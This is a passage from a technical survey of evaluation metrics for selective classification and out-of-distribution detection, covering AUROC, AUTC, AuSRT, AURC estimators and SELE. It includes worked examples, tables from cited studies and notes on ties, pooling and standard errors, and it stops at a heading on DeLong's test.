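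A partial area is a compromise between using one threshold and using all of them. Richardson and colleagues simulated two classifiers whose ROC curves cross, one better at low FPR and the other at high FPR. The full area did not distinguish them, but the area up to an FPR of 0.1 did, and it stayed constant when the class shares changed. They rescale the partial area so that a random score still gets 0.5. It is a reasonable choice for a user who can't let through more than one outlier in ten but has not yet fixed a threshold.

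### The choice of outliers

AUROC depends strongly on which outliers are used, but not on how many there are. Franc and colleagues measured it for one ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier on five outlier sets. The table shows their results for MSP and for Residual, a score based on how much of an image's internal representation lies outside the directions that training images mainly occupy.

| Outlier set | Contents | MSP | Residual |
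|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet | 72.1% | 43.3% |
| NINCO | manually checked images, mostly of species | 80.0% | 52.8% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of texture, such as braided or wrinkled | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| OpenImage-O | manually selected images from a general collection | 84.9% | 60.9% |
| iNaturalist | 110 classes of plants | 88.4% | 50.7% |

Every row of the MSP column uses the same classifier, score and ID images, so only the outliers can explain why the average FPR is 28% on SSB-Hard and 12% on iNaturalist. The outliers can also change how the scoring methods rank. Residual is worse than random on SSB-Hard but better than MSP on Textures.

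These reversals don't always happen. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10, once on outliers similar to the ID images and once on very different ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and a similar comparison on photographs of faces gave 0.74. The ranking within one set of methods can therefore stay stable even if the AUROC values differ widely, but a new kind of score may not rank as consistently.

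With several outlier sets, one can either average their AUROCs or pool their images and compute a single AUROC. Each outlier contributes the fraction of ID inputs ranked above it, so the pooled AUROC is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of outlier images in each set. For MSP, the plain average of the five values is 81.5%, while pooling gives about 77.5% because more than half of the outlier images come from SSB-Hard, the hardest set. Authors should report the separate values, or at least say how they averaged them.

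### Separation at a fixed threshold, and AUTC

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distance between them. A detector can therefore have a perfect AUROC although its ID inputs and outliers have almost the same scores, and a user then has to place the threshold very precisely. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticised this in 2023 and proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which penalises poor separation. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, describes AUTC and notes that, like AUROC, it does not depend on whether ID inputs are classified correctly.

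AUTC takes scores between 0 and 1 and averages the two error rates over all thresholds τ:

AUTC = ½ · [ ∫ FPR(τ) dτ + ∫ (1 − TPR(τ)) dτ ], with both integrals from 0 to 1

Lower is better. The integrals are simple to work out. The selector accepts an outlier with score s at every threshold up to s, so that outlier adds s to the first integral, before averaging. It rejects an ID input with score s at every threshold above s, which adds 1 − s to the second. Therefore

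AUTC = ½ · (1 − mean ID score + mean outlier score),

and the metric measures only the distance between two averages.

In the example below, the first two rows show score B on two different scales, and the third shows score A on one scale.

| Score | ID inputs | Outliers | AUROC | AUTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, wide gap | 1, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| B, narrow gap | 1, 0.54, 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.47, 0.46, 0 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
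| A | 1, 0.99, 0.97, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

The two versions of B rank the ten inputs identically, so they are equally good selectors, but their AUTC values differ by a factor of more than five. AUTC also ranks A ahead of the narrow version of B, although A accepts outliers at thresholds where B would accept none. The same objection applies to any metric that changes with the scale of the scores.

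The criticism is still partly valid where the scale is fixed in advance. If a regulation or an interface requires a threshold of 0.5, or if people read the scores as probabilities, the distance from 0.5 matters. A wide gap between ID and outlier scores protects against drift, meaning small changes in the scores after deployment, only if the drift has a fixed size on the final scale. If the network's raw outputs drift and a later function stretches them, it stretches the drift too. A developer who sets the threshold from data, for example at the score that 95% of ID validation inputs exceed, gains nothing from a lower AUTC alone.

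Rescaling the scores is guaranteed to leave AUROC unchanged only if the same function is applied to ID inputs and outliers. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) shows how AUROC can change when the functions differ. McNamara fine-tuned a language model, Llama3-8B, on multiple-choice questions and scored its uncertainty as the number of answer options divided by the total evidence for them. Adding an empty fifth option to every question, both ID and outlier, left AUROC at 0.581. Adding it only to the outliers raised AUROC to 0.851, although the model's predictions did not change.

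McNamara found this mismatch in the released code of a published method. The code assumed five options per question for an outlier set in which 99.5% of the questions have four. Several projects appear to have inherited this setting from an earlier project. Correcting the number lowered the method's AUROC on one outlier set from 0.961 to 0.596.

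## Computing the area under the risk versus true-positive-rate curve (AuSRT)

In the running example, score A has the better AURC and score B the better AUROC, so the two metrics do not determine which score to use. Franc and colleagues combine the aims behind both metrics in one optimisation problem, and AuSRT is the area under the corresponding curve of risk against true-positive rate.

### The SCOD problem

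The user sets two numbers. TPRmin is the smallest fraction of ID inputs that the selector must accept, and α, between 0 and 1, is the relative cost of accepting outliers. The problem is then to find the classifier and selector that

minimise (1 − α) · selective risk + α · FPR, subject to TPR ≥ TPRmin.

The goal is to minimise the SCOD risk. Without the TPR constraint, a selector could lower this risk by accepting only a few very safe inputs. When α = 0, the problem reduces to ordinary selective classification, and when α = 1, it reduces to outlier detection at a required TPR.

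When score A accepts its first six inputs (c c o c o w), the selective risk is 0.25 and the FPR is 0.4. The SCOD risk is 0.325 at α = 0.5 and 0.288 at α = 0.25.

The weight α applies to rates, so it does not fix how much one accepted outlier counts relative to one accepted error. Suppose a test set has 1,000 ID inputs and 100 outliers, and the selector accepts 800 of the ID inputs. One percentage point of selective risk is then 8 errors, and one point of FPR is one outlier, so at α = 0.5 an accepted outlier counts as much as 8 accepted errors. If the test set had 1,000 outliers, one point of FPR would be 10 outliers, and an accepted outlier would count as much as 0.8 accepted errors.

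Xia and Bouganis had instead averaged the losses over all accepted inputs, both in-distribution inputs and outliers, so their measure of risk depends on how common outliers are.

### Why the constraint is on TPR

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* stops the selector from rejecting too much by limiting the fraction of all inputs it rejects, which is equivalent to setting a minimum total coverage. Franc and colleagues constrain TPR instead, because total coverage depends on the share of outliers.

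Score B ranks all five ID inputs ahead of the five outliers, so a total coverage of 0.5 accepts exactly the ID inputs. If the stream contained 50 outliers instead of five, all still ranked last, a total coverage of 0.5 would require accepting 28 of the 55 inputs, including 23 outliers, even though the score separates the two groups perfectly. A minimum TPR of 1 would still accept only the five ID inputs.

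Neither the SCOD risk nor the TPR constraint depends on the share of outliers, so the same selector is optimal whether outliers of a given kind are rare or common.

### The calculation

The AuSRT curve plots the lowest achievable SCOD risk against TPRmin. This risk includes the FPR as well as selective risk. Because TPR equals coverage over ID inputs, plotting selective risk alone against TPR gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under that curve is AURC.

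With n ID inputs in the test set, the calculation has five steps:

1. Rank all inputs by score, ID and outliers together, with the most acceptable first.
2. For every k from 1 to n, place the threshold at the k-th ID input. Record the selective risk R_k among the first k ID inputs and the fraction F_k of outliers ranked ahead of the k-th.
3. Compute the SCOD risk S_k = (1 − α) · R_k + α · F_k.
4. Replace each S_k with the lowest value among S_k, S_(k+1), …, S_n.
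5. Average the n results.

Step 2 needs only one threshold for each k, because lowering it further without reaching the next ID input could only let in more outliers. When the required TPR is between (k − 1)/n and k/n, the selector must accept at least k ID inputs, so the curve is a staircase with n steps of equal width. The average in step 5 is therefore exactly the area under the curve.

The table shows the SCOD risk for the example at α = 0.5.

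| ID inputs accepted (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | |
| Score A | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.185 |
| Score B, before step 4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.148 |
| Score B, after step 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.115 |

Step 4 is needed because the user sets a minimum TPR, which a selector may exceed. Suppose a user of score B needs a TPR of at least 0.4. Accepting two ID inputs, c and w, gives a SCOD risk of 0.250. Accepting four, c w c c, also meets the requirement and lowers the SCOD risk to 0.125, because it adds two correct answers and no errors. Score A's SCOD risk never falls as k increases, so step 4 leaves it unchanged. The step can be done quickly by going from right to left and keeping the lowest value found so far.

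Li and colleagues use a similar idea in DS-AURC, a metric for classifiers that apply one threshold for outliers and another for likely errors. In each narrow band of coverage, they keep the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves.

At α = 0.5, B has the lower AuSRT, with or without step 4. At α = 0.25, errors weigh three times as much as outliers and the order reverses. A scores 0.158, while B scores 0.223 before step 4 and 0.173 after it. An AuSRT reported without its α is therefore hard to interpret.

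### AuSRT as a weighted average of AURC and AUROC

Without step 4, AuSRT is the average of the n values S_k, which splits into two averages:

AuSRT = (1 − α) · (R_1 + … + R_n)/n + α · (F_1 + … + F_n)/n

The first average is AURC. The second is the average FPR over the n levels of TPR, which equals 1 − AUROC. So

AuSRT = (1 − α) · AURC + α · (1 − AUROC).

This identity follows from Franc and colleagues' definitions, though they do not state it. At α = 0.5 it gives 0.5 · 0.130 + 0.5 · 0.24 = 0.185 for score A and 0.5 · 0.297 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.148 for score B, as in the table.

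Their published results allow a check on real data. The table uses their ResNet-50 classifier, with ImageNet as the ID data and SSB-Hard as the outliers. ASH (activation shaping) simplifies the activations in a late layer of the network before scoring the input. All values are percentages, and α is 0.5.

| Score | AURC | 1 − AUROC | AuSRT from the formula | Published AuSRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
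| MSP | 6.95 | 27.91 | 17.43 | 17.43 |
| ASH | 11.32 | 27.12 | 19.22 | 19.03 |

The formula reproduces the published MSP value exactly and comes within about 0.01 points for seven other scores. The published ASH value is about 0.19 points below the formula's on all five outlier sets. The gap is in the expected direction, because step 4 can only lower the result. Since its size is about the same on every outlier set, the cause probably lies in the ID inputs. ASH may rank a cluster of errors at the top, where the selector has accepted almost no outliers yet. Step 4 would remove the resulting bump in the curve.

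When a paper reports AUROC and AURC, computed as an average of the n risks, but not AuSRT, a reader can use the formula to approximate AuSRT for any α. The result is a slight overestimate wherever step 4 matters.

The formula also gives reference points for judging an AuSRT value. In the example, an uninformative score has an AURC of 0.4 and an AUROC of 0.5, so its AuSRT at α = 0.5 is 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.45. The best possible order, c c c w w o o o o o, has an AuSRT of 0.5 · 0.130 = 0.065. Scores A and B are both much closer to 0.065 than to 0.45.

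With equal weights (α = 0.5), the outlier term can contribute much more to AuSRT than the risk term. In the MSP row, it accounts for 14.0 of the 17.4 points. A selector's average FPR can easily be 20% or 30%, while the selective risk of an accurate classifier stays well below that. When the classifier is accurate, differences in outlier detection will therefore often determine which score has the better AuSRT.

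The two parts of AuSRT also weight mistakes differently. If an error is at position j among the ID inputs and the next ID input is classified correctly, swapping the two lowers AuSRT by (1 − α)/(n · j), which is largest at the top of the ranking. Moving an outlier behind one more ID input lowers AuSRT by α/(n · m) at any position, where m is the number of outliers. At α = 0.5, moving score B's first error down one place lowers AuSRT by 0.05, and moving score A's first outlier behind the next ID input lowers it by 0.02.

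The identity fails when scores are tied. Suppose a score gives all ten inputs the same value. Its only usable threshold accepts everything, so the SCOD risk at every TPR level is 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.70, and so is the AuSRT. The formula gives 0.45, because AUROC counts each tied pair as one half. A selector can achieve 0.45 if it may accept inputs at random, which Franc and colleagues' definition allows. Code that breaks ties in file order can produce yet another value, so it helps to check how many scores tie before comparing AuSRT values.

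### The best possible score

Franc and colleagues also derive the selector that solves the SCOD problem when the distributions of ID inputs and outliers are known. They first show that the best classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss for each input, whatever the selector does. The best selector then depends on two quantities.

- **The conditional risk r(x)** is the expected loss of the classifier's prediction on x, if x is an ID input. With 0/1 loss it is the probability that the prediction is wrong, which 1 − MSP estimates.
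- **The likelihood ratio g(x)** is the density of x among outliers divided by its density among ID inputs. It is high for inputs that are much more typical of outliers.

The best selector accepts the inputs with the lowest values of

s(x) = r(x) + [α · TPRmin / (1 − α)] · g(x)

and lowers the threshold just far enough to reach TPRmin. For α = 1, s(x) is simply g(x). The theorem holds for any fixed classifier, including a poor one, as long as r(x) is that classifier's own risk.

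The proof has three steps. First, a selector never needs to accept more ID inputs than TPRmin requires. If it accepts more, it can reject a random fraction of the inputs it accepts. This removes errors and correct answers in equal proportion, so the selective risk stays the same while the FPR falls.

Second, once the TPR is fixed at TPRmin, accepting an input x adds its ID density p(x) to the TPR. It also adds (1 − α) · r(x) · p(x) / TPRmin to the SCOD risk for possible errors, and α times its outlier density for possible outliers.

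Third, the cheapest way to reach the required TPR is to accept inputs in order of cost per unit of benefit, as a shopper on a budget would buy the goods with the lowest price per kilo. Dividing the cost by p(x) gives

(1 − α) · r(x) / TPRmin + α · g(x),

and multiplying by TPRmin/(1 − α), which does not change the order, gives s(x).

The weight on g grows with TPRmin, so the best order of two inputs can depend on how many ID inputs the user wants to accept. In the table, α is 0.5, so the weight equals TPRmin. The first input is typical of the training data but hard to label, and the second is easy to label but unusual.

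| Input | r | g | s at TPRmin = 0.5 | s at TPRmin = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous but familiar | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Clear but unfamiliar | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The selector should prefer the unfamiliar input at TPRmin = 0.5 and, by a narrow margin, the ambiguous one at 0.9. AuSRT evaluates a single ranking at every TPR, so a score that is optimal at 90% TPR may not be optimal across the whole curve.

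### Why a score for one task is not enough

A confidence score such as MSP contains information about r but generally not about g, while a likelihood ratio contains g but not r. Each is optimal at one end of the range of α. In between, a score built for one task is optimal only by luck, for instance if the outliers are exactly the inputs that are hard for the classifier.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* derives the same kind of rule for its own version of the problem, a threshold on a weighted sum of r and g. It also shows that MSP can fail badly when the outliers belong to a class that was missing from the training data. Suppose a network is trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and the test images also include aeroplanes. If an image has an 89% probability of being an aeroplane, 10% of being a dog and 1% of being a cat, the network rescales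 the last two to add up to one, so its MSP is 10/11, or 91%. If every image were equally likely to be a cat or a dog, MSP would be 0.5 for all of them and could not rank them, however much the probability of an aeroplane varied.

The likelihood ratio has the opposite weakness. A blurred photograph from the training distribution that could equally be a cat or a dog has a low g, so a selector based on g accepts it, and the classifier is wrong on such photographs half the time. Paplhám and colleagues note that the likelihood ratio is no longer the best score when outlier detection is combined with the classifier's own task, as in SCOD.

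Franc and colleagues tested the theorem on ImageNet and SSB-Hard. They estimated r as 1 − MSP and learned g by training a model to separate ID images from outliers. They trained it on up to half of the outlier images and evaluated on the rest. The published version compares four selectors at α = 0.5, with parameters tuned for 90% TPR. The values are percentages.

| Selector | AuSRT | SCOD risk at 90% TPR |
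|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of r and g | 5.84 | 13.88 |
| SIRC, with the same r and g | 6.53 | 15.52 |
| g alone | 14.11 | 15.11 |
| r alone | 17.43 | 45.3 |

Xia and Bouganis proposed SIRC, which combines two scores by multiplying 1 − MSP by a factor that grows when the second score marks the input as unusual. If MSP is exactly 1, the product is 0 whatever the second score is, so SIRC treats the input as fully acceptable, while a weighted sum can still reject it.

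At 90% TPR, g alone does almost as well as the weighted sum, but its AuSRT is more than twice the weighted sum's. A selector that must accept 90% of ID inputs has little room to reject errors, so the result depends mostly on outliers. At a lower TPR it can reject many more ID inputs, so knowing which ones are likely errors helps more. Franc and colleagues tuned these selectors with the test data and learned g from outliers of the same kind, so the figures show what is possible with good estimates, not what a developer can expect in practice.

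#### The scale of the likelihood ratio

The weighted sum is optimal only if g is on the scale of a true likelihood ratio. AUROC depends only on how g ranks the inputs, but rescaling g changes its weight relative to r in the sum.

The published results for existing outlier scores illustrate the problem. GradNorm, which is based on the size of the network's gradients, has an AuSRT of 23.95% on SSB-Hard. Adding it to 1 − MSP with the weight from the theorem gives 23.92%, almost the same, which suggests that GradNorm's values are large enough to swamp the other term. For another outlier score, ODIN, the same sum gives 17.40%, almost the same as MSP alone, presumably because ODIN's values are too small to matter. Tuning the weight on the test data lowers the AuSRT of the GradNorm combination to 17.36%.

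This helps explain a disagreement about how to combine scores. Xia and Bouganis argued against a weighted sum because, with the outlier scores they used, it lost much of the separation between correct and incorrect predictions. Franc and colleagues confirm that SIRC sometimes beats the sum when both use existing outlier scores. With GradNorm on SSB-Hard, SIRC reached 17.00%. Their theorem supports the sum when the second quantity is a good estimate of the likelihood ratio.

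#### Estimating the likelihood ratio

Estimating g requires information about the outliers. Franc and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm trained only on ID data can come close to the best selector for every distribution of outliers. Such an algorithm therefore has to assume something about the outliers.

The paper's own method, POSCOD, trains a model to distinguish the ID training data from a batch of unlabelled inputs, which a developer can record from a system in use. The batch mixes ID inputs and outliers in unknown proportions. The more typical an input is of outliers, the higher the probability the model gives that it came from the batch. A formula converts this probability into g.

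The conversion requires the share of outliers in the batch, which POSCOD estimates. Because the batch also contains ID inputs, even an input that looks nothing like an outlier could have come from it. The model's probability that an input belongs to the training data therefore has a ceiling below 1. If the batch and the training sample are equally large and half of the batch consists of outliers, the ceiling is 2/3. POSCOD fits the ceiling along with the rest of the model and calculates the share of outliers from it.

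The AuSRT of the weighted sum with POSCOD's estimate of g depends on the share of outliers in the batch. On SSB-Hard, it was 5.88% when half of the batch were outliers and 17.20% when a tenth were, barely better than plain MSP's 17.43%. On the iNaturalist plant images, which are easier to tell from ImageNet, the same drop in outliers raised AuSRT only from 4.12% to 4.54%.

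## Estimating the three areas from a finite test set

Another test set of the same size would give different areas. Developers usually want to know the population value, which is the area that the same classifier and score would have on unlimited data. The AUROC estimate is unbiased, and its standard error has a well-known formula. AURC is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on a few confident inputs, and errors in both estimates also affect AuSRT.

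### Two estimators of AURC

In the population, an error on input x has the weight −ln(1 − G(x)), where G(x) is the input's rank percentile by confidence. A test set gives only the input's rank r among the n ID inputs, from 1 for the least confident to n for the most confident. Two formulas turn this rank into a weight:

harmonic weight = H(n) − H(n − r), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

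logarithmic weight = −ln(1 − r/(n + 1))

An input's harmonic weight is the sum 1/j + … + 1/n from the AURC calculation, where j = n − r + 1 is the input's position from the top. These weights therefore give exactly the usual AURC.

Zhou and colleagues derive both formulas from the same argument. The percentiles of n randomly drawn inputs behave like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the r-th smallest of these is r/(n + 1) on average. The logarithmic weight substitutes this average for G in −ln(1 − G). The harmonic weight instead averages −ln(1 − G) over the distribution of the r-th smallest percentile.

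Light bulb lifetimes show why that average is a sum of fractions. If G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, −ln(1 − G) has the same distribution as the lifetime of a bulb with an exponentially distributed lifetime and a mean of one year. With n such bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/n years on average. The next takes another 1/(n − 1) years on average, because n − 1 bulbs remain. The average time until the r-th failure is therefore 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − r + 1), which is H(n) − H(n − r).

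The table applies both to the running example, along with a third weight, r/n, which belongs to the SELE score discussed below.

| Position (most confident first) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average weight | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 2.283 | 1.283 | 0.783 | 0.450 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.130 | 0.297 |
| Logarithmic | 1.792 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.182 | 0.834 | 0.118 | 0.256 |
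| SELE | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.120 | 0.200 |

The logarithmic estimate is always the lower of the first two, because −ln(1 − G) is convex and its average therefore exceeds its value at the average G. The gap shrinks quickly as the test set grows, with the logarithmic weights averaging 0.982 for 128 inputs and 0.997 for 1,024. An uninformative score should have an AURC equal to the error rate, so the logarithmic estimate for such a score is too low on average by about 1.8% with 128 inputs and 0.3% with 1,024.

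### Bias and sampling error

Neither estimator is exactly right on average. Zhou and colleagues give the bias of the harmonic weight for an input whose true percentile is G as a sum over all the ranks the input could receive. The sum simplifies to

bias = 1/n − (Gⁿ/n + Gⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) + …).

The bracket is close to zero unless G lies within roughly 1/n of the top. Almost every weight is therefore too large by 1/n, and the weights of the few most confident inputs are too small. Multiplying by the loss and averaging over inputs gives the approximate bias of AURC itself:

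bias of AURC ≈ (error rate − error rate among the most confident inputs) / n

For a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time but almost never on the inputs it ranks highest, the AURC estimate is too high by about 0.025 with 8 test inputs, 0.0016 with 128 and 0.00002 with 10,000. If the true AURC were 0.05, the first error would be 50% of the true value and the last would be negligible. With 0/1 loss, the bias is at most 1/n in either direction, where n is the number of test inputs.

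Sampling error is the larger problem. The waiting times in the bulb comparison are independent, so their variances add up to 1/n² + … + 1/(n − r + 1)², which also gives the uncertainty of each weight. The table shows the result for a test set of 1,000 ID inputs.

| Position from the top | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic weight | 7.49 | 4.66 | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| Standard error of the weight | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

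Zhou and colleagues approximate the squared error as G/(n(1 − G) + 1), which rises steeply as G approaches 1. The standard error for the top-ranked input stays near 1.28 for any large n, so a larger test set only reduces that input's share in the average.

From these errors Zhou and colleagues derive how fast the estimate approaches the population value. The estimate's error has two parts. One comes from using estimated weights instead of true ones and shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n). The other comes from averaging over a finite sample and shrinks as 1/√n. The slower rate bounds the total, so their Proposition 3.6 gives √(ln n / n) for both estimators. Their abstract gives the rate as √(ln n)/n, which would be far faster, but the proof supports the version in the proposition. At that rate, going from 1,000 to 4,000 inputs cuts the error bound by 45%.

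The convergence rate does not give the size of the estimation error for a particular test set. If the score is uninformative, the classifier's errors fall at random ranks, and the standard error of AURC is √(2r(1 − r)/n), where r is the error rate. This is √2 times the standard error of the error rate, and it equals 0.018 when r = 0.2 and n = 1,000. An informative score has fewer errors at the ranks with large weights, so its AURC usually has a smaller standard error, which the bootstrap described below can estimate.

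Zhou and colleagues tested the estimators on classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Amazon product reviews, where the classifier predicts the star rating. They randomly split each test set into batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs, ranked the inputs by MSP, and compared the estimate from each batch with the AURC of the whole test set. Both estimators approached the full value as the batches grew, and the logarithmic one stayed below the harmonic one. The loss function mattered more than the confidence score. Replacing 0/1 loss with cross-entropy, which can become very large for a confident error, made the estimates vary much more.

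The harmonic weights have the smaller squared error in theory, but Zhou and colleagues report that these weights estimated AURC less accurately in practice. The difference matters little at ordinary test-set sizes. The harmonic form is the better default because it matches the AURC in most published tables.

### The SELE score

Franc, Prusa and Voracek introduced SELE in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) as a substitute for AURC that is easier to optimise. They used it to learn an uncertainty score for an already trained classifier. SELE weights each error by r/n, its rank as a fraction of the test set.

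SELE never exceeds AURC. The harmonic weight of an input with rank r is a sum of r fractions, each at least 1/n, so it is at least r/n, the weight SELE uses. As the test set grows, SELE approaches the average of G times the loss, which is a different quantity from AURC, so more data does not remove the difference.

This explains why SELE underestimated AURC with every confidence score in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, and why its error sometimes grew with the batch size. Ranks start at 1/n instead of 0, which raises SELE in small batches and offsets part of the underestimate. As the batch size grows, this effect shrinks and SELE falls further below AURC.

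Doubling SELE does not make it an accurate estimate of AURC. Zhou and colleagues refuted the claim by Franc, Prusa and Voracek that twice SELE is an upper bound on AURC. Their counterexample has five inputs, of which only the most confident is wrong. That error has a harmonic weight of 2.283, but its doubled SELE weight is only 2. In large samples, doubling gives too much weight to errors below about the 80th percentile of confidence and too little to errors above it. A good score puts most errors at low percentiles G, where the AURC weight, −ln(1 − G), is close to the SELE weight, G, so twice SELE is nearly twice AURC. Twice SELE matches AURC on average only when the score is uninformative.

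SELE measures a useful quantity, the share of all inputs that are accepted errors, averaged over the n coverages. It therefore equals AUGRC, the area that Traub and colleagues later proposed as a replacement for AURC.

### AURC as a training loss

The weighted form turns AURC into an average of one term per input, so a developer can compute it on a training batch and minimise it directly. Zhou and colleagues did this to fine-tune a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Its AURC on the test set was 0.0447, compared with 0.0497 after the same fine-tuning with cross-entropy. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the weights as rewards for a language model that states its confidence, positive for correct answers and negative for errors. The method ranked 1,536 answers at a time, and when it ranked only 512, the AURC on unfamiliar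 kinds of question rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

The large weights on the most confident inputs are a drawback here. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that the order among very confident inputs often means little, and they cap the weight above a chosen confidence.

### Ties, integration and pooling

The choice of formula, the treatment of ties, the grid of thresholds and the merging of test folds can all change a published AURC.

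The random-order rule in *ShiftGuard* is one way to make AURC independent of file order when scores are tied. The formula that Zhou and colleagues start from instead gives every input in a tied group the risk that results from accepting the whole group, because a fixed threshold cannot accept only part of it. If score A gave its two errors the same value, the random-order rule would still yield 0.130, while the whole-group rule would yield 0.160.

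The difference is largest for scores with few distinct values, such as the yes/no flag in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*. When Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, answers school mathematics problems, the flag accepts 56.3% of the answers. Overall accuracy is 84.6%, and it is 9.62 percentage points higher for accepted answers than for rejected ones. From these figures, the error rates are 11.2% among accepted answers and 20.8% among rejected ones. The same flag then has several possible AURCs:

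| Convention | AURC of the flag |
|---|---|
| Area up to the flag's own coverage only | 0.063 |
| Random order within each group | 0.123 |
| Whole groups only | 0.130 |
| For comparison, an uninformative score | 0.154 |

Comparing the flag with a continuous score requires the same convention for both. The flag's value of 0.063 would look excellent next to the full area of almost any other score, because it omits the 43.7% of coverages where the risk is highest.

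**Integration.** Averaging the n risks treats the curve as a staircase. Joining its points with straight lines from coverage 1/n to 1 subtracts half of the first and last steps:

trapezoidal AURC = AURC − (R₁ + Rₙ)/(2n)

This accounts for the drop from 0.297 to 0.257 for score B in the earlier comparison of formulas. On 10,000 inputs with an error rate of 0.2, the subtraction changes AURC by only 0.00001. It can matter on a few hundred inputs with a very accurate classifier, because AURC is then tiny.

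The convention is more error-prone when a program sweeps a grid of thresholds instead of stepping through the inputs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* takes the points from such a sweep, sorts them by coverage and joins them with straight lines. In one test on checking scientific claims, with abstention switched off, every prediction was wrong, so the risk was 1 at every coverage. The AURC should therefore have been 1, but the paper reports 0.843 for one language model and 0.833 for another.

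This probably happened because many inputs shared the highest confidence values, so even the strictest threshold that accepted any inputs accepted about 16% of them, and the area to the left of that point was missing. This error would make a confidence score with large ties at the top look better than it is. Dividing by the width of the integrated range, or running the calculation on a classifier that is always wrong, reveals the problem.

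In cross-validation, researchers split the data into folds and test a separate classifier on each fold after training it on the others. They can then average the folds' AURCs or merge all predictions into a single ranking. Merging can raise the area even if every fold is ranked perfectly. Suppose two folds each have the ranking c c w (two correct predictions, then a wrong one), which is perfect and has an AURC of 0.111. If every confidence in the first fold is higher than any in the second, the merged ranking is c c w c c w, and its AURC is 0.186.

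Albzour and Lam report both versions for their cell images. The better single network had a mean AURC of 0.0045 over the five folds and a pooled AURC of 0.0072. Averaging two networks gave 0.0022 and 0.0020, which cut the fold mean by about half and the pooled value by 72%. The fold mean is the better summary, because nobody would deploy five separately trained classifiers behind one shared threshold. It is still noisy, since each fold has about 183 images and the single network made about six errors per fold (31 in total). The single network's AURC had a standard deviation of 0.0018 across folds, which is 40% of the mean.

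### The standard error of AUROC

The AUROC of a test set is an unbiased estimate, because a random ID input in the test set outranks a random outlier with the same probability as in the population. Its precision depends on the number of inputs rather than the number of pairs, because the pairs are not independent. With 45,000 ID inputs and 49,000 outliers, an ID input with an unusually low score ranks below many of the outliers, so many pairs are misranked together.

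Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that accounts for this. With A for the AUROC, n ID inputs and m outliers,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n · m)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q₁ is the probability that two random ID inputs both rank ahead of the same outlier, and Q₂ is the probability that one ID input ranks ahead of two random outliers. If pairs were independent, both would equal A² and only the first term would remain.

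For an AUROC of 0.72, close to that of MSP on the SSB-Hard outliers, Q₁ is 0.5625, Q₂ is 0.6028 and A² is 0.5184. With the sample sizes above,

SE² = (0.2 + 1,984 + 4,135) / 2,205,000,000 = 0.00000278

and the standard error is about 0.0017. A 95% interval is therefore roughly 0.717 to 0.723. Treating the 2.2 billion pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.00001, which is about 170 times too small.

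For large samples the formula reduces to (Q₁ − A²)/m + (Q₂ − A²)/n, with one term for each sample. With 100 outliers instead of 49,000, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.021, and adding ID images would not lower it. The standard error reflects only the random sampling of images from one collection. The AUROCs of MSP on the easiest and hardest of the five ImageNet outlier sets differ by nearly 100 standard errors.

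*Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) points out that the variance of an AUROC is largest near 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 as the value approaches 0 or 1. This causes problems with small samples. Score A has an AUROC of 0.76 and a standard error of 0.16, so the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors reaches 1.07, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Computing the interval on the scale ln(A/(1 − A)) and converting it back gives 0.36 to 0.95. Score B has an AUROC of 1, so the formula gives a standard error of 0, even though five ID inputs and five outliers are very little evidence.

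The expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ are exact only if the scores in both groups follow exponential distributions. The standard error they give can depend on which group counts as positive, although the true standard error does not. In *ShiftGuard*, for example, MSP has a failure AUROC of 0.923 on 9,292 correct predictions and 708 errors. The formula gives a standard error of 0.003 if the correct predictions are the positive class and 0.007 if the errors are.

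#### Comparing two scores with DeLong's test

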